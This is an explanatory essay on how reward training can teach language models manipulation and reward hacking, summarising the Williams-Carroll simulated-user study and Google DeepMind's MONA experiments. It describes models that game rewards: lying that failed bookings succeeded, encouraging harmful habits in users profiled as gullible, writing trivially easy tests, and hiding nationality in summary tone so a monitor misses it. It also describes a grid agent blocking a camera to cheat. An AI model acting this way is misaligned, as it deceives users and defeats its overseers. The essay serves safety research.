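*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on manipulation learned from user feedback. The researchers started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama model and rewarded it for the approval of simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | Assistant replies rated | What the model learned |
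|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | To encourage harmful habits, such as gambling |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with extreme views |
| Booking a flight, room, table or event | 2 | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or talk users out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | 2 | To nudge users toward the action |

Another language model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. When a conversation had two replies, the researchers averaged the scores. They treated the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. Every reply in a conversation got the same label, so in two-reply conversations a high score for the second reply could help the first get rewarded too.

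In the therapy setting, the researchers also had only some users reward harmful encouragement. The model could read a short profile of each user, and these users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when such users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another version, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, and the model learned to target the users who liked red.

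Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior. Scores often stayed about the same even when every simulated user rewarded it. When only 2% of users did, scores did not differ from the original model's, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the behavior. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another AI to filter out harmful conversations often worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking.

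In this study, the targeting of the 2% came from training on a single reply, so a short horizon can be enough to teach serious manipulation. The study is often relevant to arguments about long relationships, but this result is not evidence that long horizons cause manipulation. The researchers also tried conversations of up to 10 steps, but training was unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps.

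The advice setting fits the argument more closely. The simulated user could take the risky action after the first reply, enjoy it and rate the next reply more highly, so encouraging the action earned the model more reward. But the researchers built the user's enjoyment into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic.

A second reply also helped the model work out which users to target. When users' first messages revealed little about which group they belonged to, the model struggled to tell the two groups apart in one-reply conversations but did so easily in two-reply conversations. In a version where both groups sent identical first messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and 20% of those with users who didn't. The extra turn gave the model more information as well as a longer horizon, so these results don't isolate the effect of the horizon.

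All the users were simulated, and real ones might be harder to fool. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models on simulated audiences, notes that real people can use outside knowledge and penalize made-up information. But the 2% result means the problem would remain even if most people were hard to fool.

Later work also finds that training on longer stretches of behavior doesn't stop a model from exploiting its reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model over several turns with a simulated user. The reward model's scores kept rising, while results on a separate evaluation, MindEval, improved at first and then declined. Some of the model's tricks, such as asking several questions at once, also appeared in single-turn training.

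### Rewarding a forecast of what comes next

A long horizon may encourage a model to act early in ways that win approval later, while a short one may teach it to ignore the future. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes keeping the horizon short and having the rater consider the future consequences of the model's actions. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

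In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + average of (all later rewards, discounted)

With MONA, it maximizes

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action led to, and training never passes later rewards back to the action.

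In the café example, suppose an overseer expects the owner to get good advice from the sister and adds 1.2 to the first reply's rating of 0.6, for a total of 1.8. The overseer sees that cutting the owner off from her is a bad idea and adds only 0.5 to the other reply's rating of 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The good reply scores higher, and the calculation doesn't include the high ratings the owner would later give.

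Farquhar and colleagues support this with a causal diagram. An action can influence every later situation and reward, but under MONA none of those later rewards counts toward the action's score, so the model has no incentive to control them. The model still has an incentive to make the current step look better to the overseer than it is, so MONA can't prevent flattery within a single reply. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this training, and a model might be manipulative for other reasons.

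### Three tests of a shorter horizon

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps.

The model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

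In the loan experiment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality almost never caught this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

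On a small grid, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent could block the camera's view with a box and then push in both. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, while those trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended. In a version with a neural network, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. These figures come from the released results, which Heath (2026) checked in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

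In the two language-model experiments, both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps. This makes them better evidence than the simulated-user study that a longer horizon can itself cause harm. In all three settings, an early step corrupted something that later rewards depended on, as the assistant did when it discredited the sister. But the thing corrupted was a set of tests, a summary or a camera, and none of the experiments involved a person whose opinions could change.

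Scoring the steps didn't prevent the cheating under ordinary training, because the model could pass the check on the first step and still use that step to cheat on the second. When a developer shows any part of a model's behavior to raters and scores it, including the model's written reasoning, training pushes the model to make that part look good.

### How much the rater sees, and how far credit travels

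Because the rater's view and the training horizon are separate choices, a developer can combine them in four ways. In this table, a narrow view covers either a reply and its history or a short clip. A wide view also includes what happens next, which the rater either sees or predicts.

| Rater's view | Training horizon | Example | What it can teach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Short | Standard RLHF for chat | Replies that look good at once | Flattery, and neglect of later effects |
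| Narrow | Long | Ratings of each reply, added up over a conversation | Replies that lead to higher ratings later | Making the user easier to please |
| Wide | Short | MONA | Steps whose later value the rater can foresee | Mistaken forecasts and missed opportunities |
| Wide | Long | Comparisons of whole conversations, as in MTPO | Useful plans, including some the rater wouldn't have foreseen | Influencing the user or rater over many turns |

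Showing raters a long stretch of conversation but rewarding the model over only a short one could keep some of the benefits of whole-conversation training, such as teaching the model to ask useful questions.

Who does the rating also matters. In the café example, the user is the rater, so the assistant can influence the person who rewards it. A hired rater who reads the finished conversation hasn't been cut off from anyone and may notice how the assistant talked about the sister. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't tailor its behavior to that person's weaknesses. But an outside rater can still be misled if they take the owner's growing gratitude as a sign of good advice.

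Scoring each reply separately doesn't guarantee a short horizon. Suppose a rater reads to the end, is impressed by how happy the owner seems, and gives every reply a high score. The first reply then gets credit for what followed, as it would under ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues found this effect in the loan setting when they let a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used its result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer for a forecast. The model in training again learned to hint at nationality in its summaries, because the frozen model responded to the hint.

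MONA therefore conflicts with hindsight feedback. Hindsight feedback made the shopping assistants more honest, but it also makes the reward depend on outcomes, which gives the model a reason to arrange outcomes that look good. Farquhar and colleagues consider forecasts safer for future models with superhuman abilities, and would use other methods to deal with deception in a single step. Hindsight seems better for a shopping assistant whose false claims are easy to check afterward.

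The same distinction applies to calls for longer-term data. *Position* (2026), which favors optimizing language models for well-being, argues that ratings from a single session reward replies that validate the user in the moment. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends collecting preferences over longer periods and using them as constraints or rewards in training. Developers could use this data to teach raters which replies turn out badly, so that raters judge with more information. But if developers reward a model directly for a user's satisfaction six months later, they also extend the period over which the model is trained to seek reward, and the model can gain by changing what satisfies that user.

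### Can the rater see far enough?

Step-by-step approval relies on the rater, rather than the training algorithm, to look ahead, and the rater's forecasts may be wrong. If the overseer in the café example thinks that ignoring the sister will help the owner concentrate, and adds 1.5 instead of 0.5, the bad reply gets the highest score, 1.9.

In principle, good forecasts are enough for MONA to work well. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the most reward anyone could still collect after the action. If approval instead equals the reward a particular expert would go on to collect, the trained policy does at least as well as that expert. It can do better because it picks the best next step by the expert's standard instead of copying the expert's choice. Imperfect forecasts can also work. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the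 camera setting, they could still find a horizon at which the agent did the task without cheating, though larger errors required a horizon longer than one step.

Random errors are easier to cope with than a learned overseer's consistent mistakes. Heath began to test this by replacing the perfect approval in the camera setting with models trained to recognize intended behavior and cheating. The best version never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence about both safety and ability, because the run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. After so little training, the agent had barely learned to push a box and had little chance to discover how to block the camera.

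A developer could help the overseer with a research team or a prediction market, but better forecasters can bring back the original problem. In the loan setting, traders might notice the hint about nationality and correctly predict a high reward. An overseer who relied on their forecast would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

The other drawback is that a model may never learn a good plan that its rater doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer scoring one move at a time would probably have given it a low score. In Go, the result of the game shows whether such moves work, so there is little reason to give them up. The café owner's satisfaction is a much less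 reliable measure, and a strategy that raises it for reasons the rater can't follow could be excellent advice or manipulation.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiments don't measure how many good plans would be lost by using MONA, because the extra reward it prevented in those experiments came from cheating. In 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They recommended MONA for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them.
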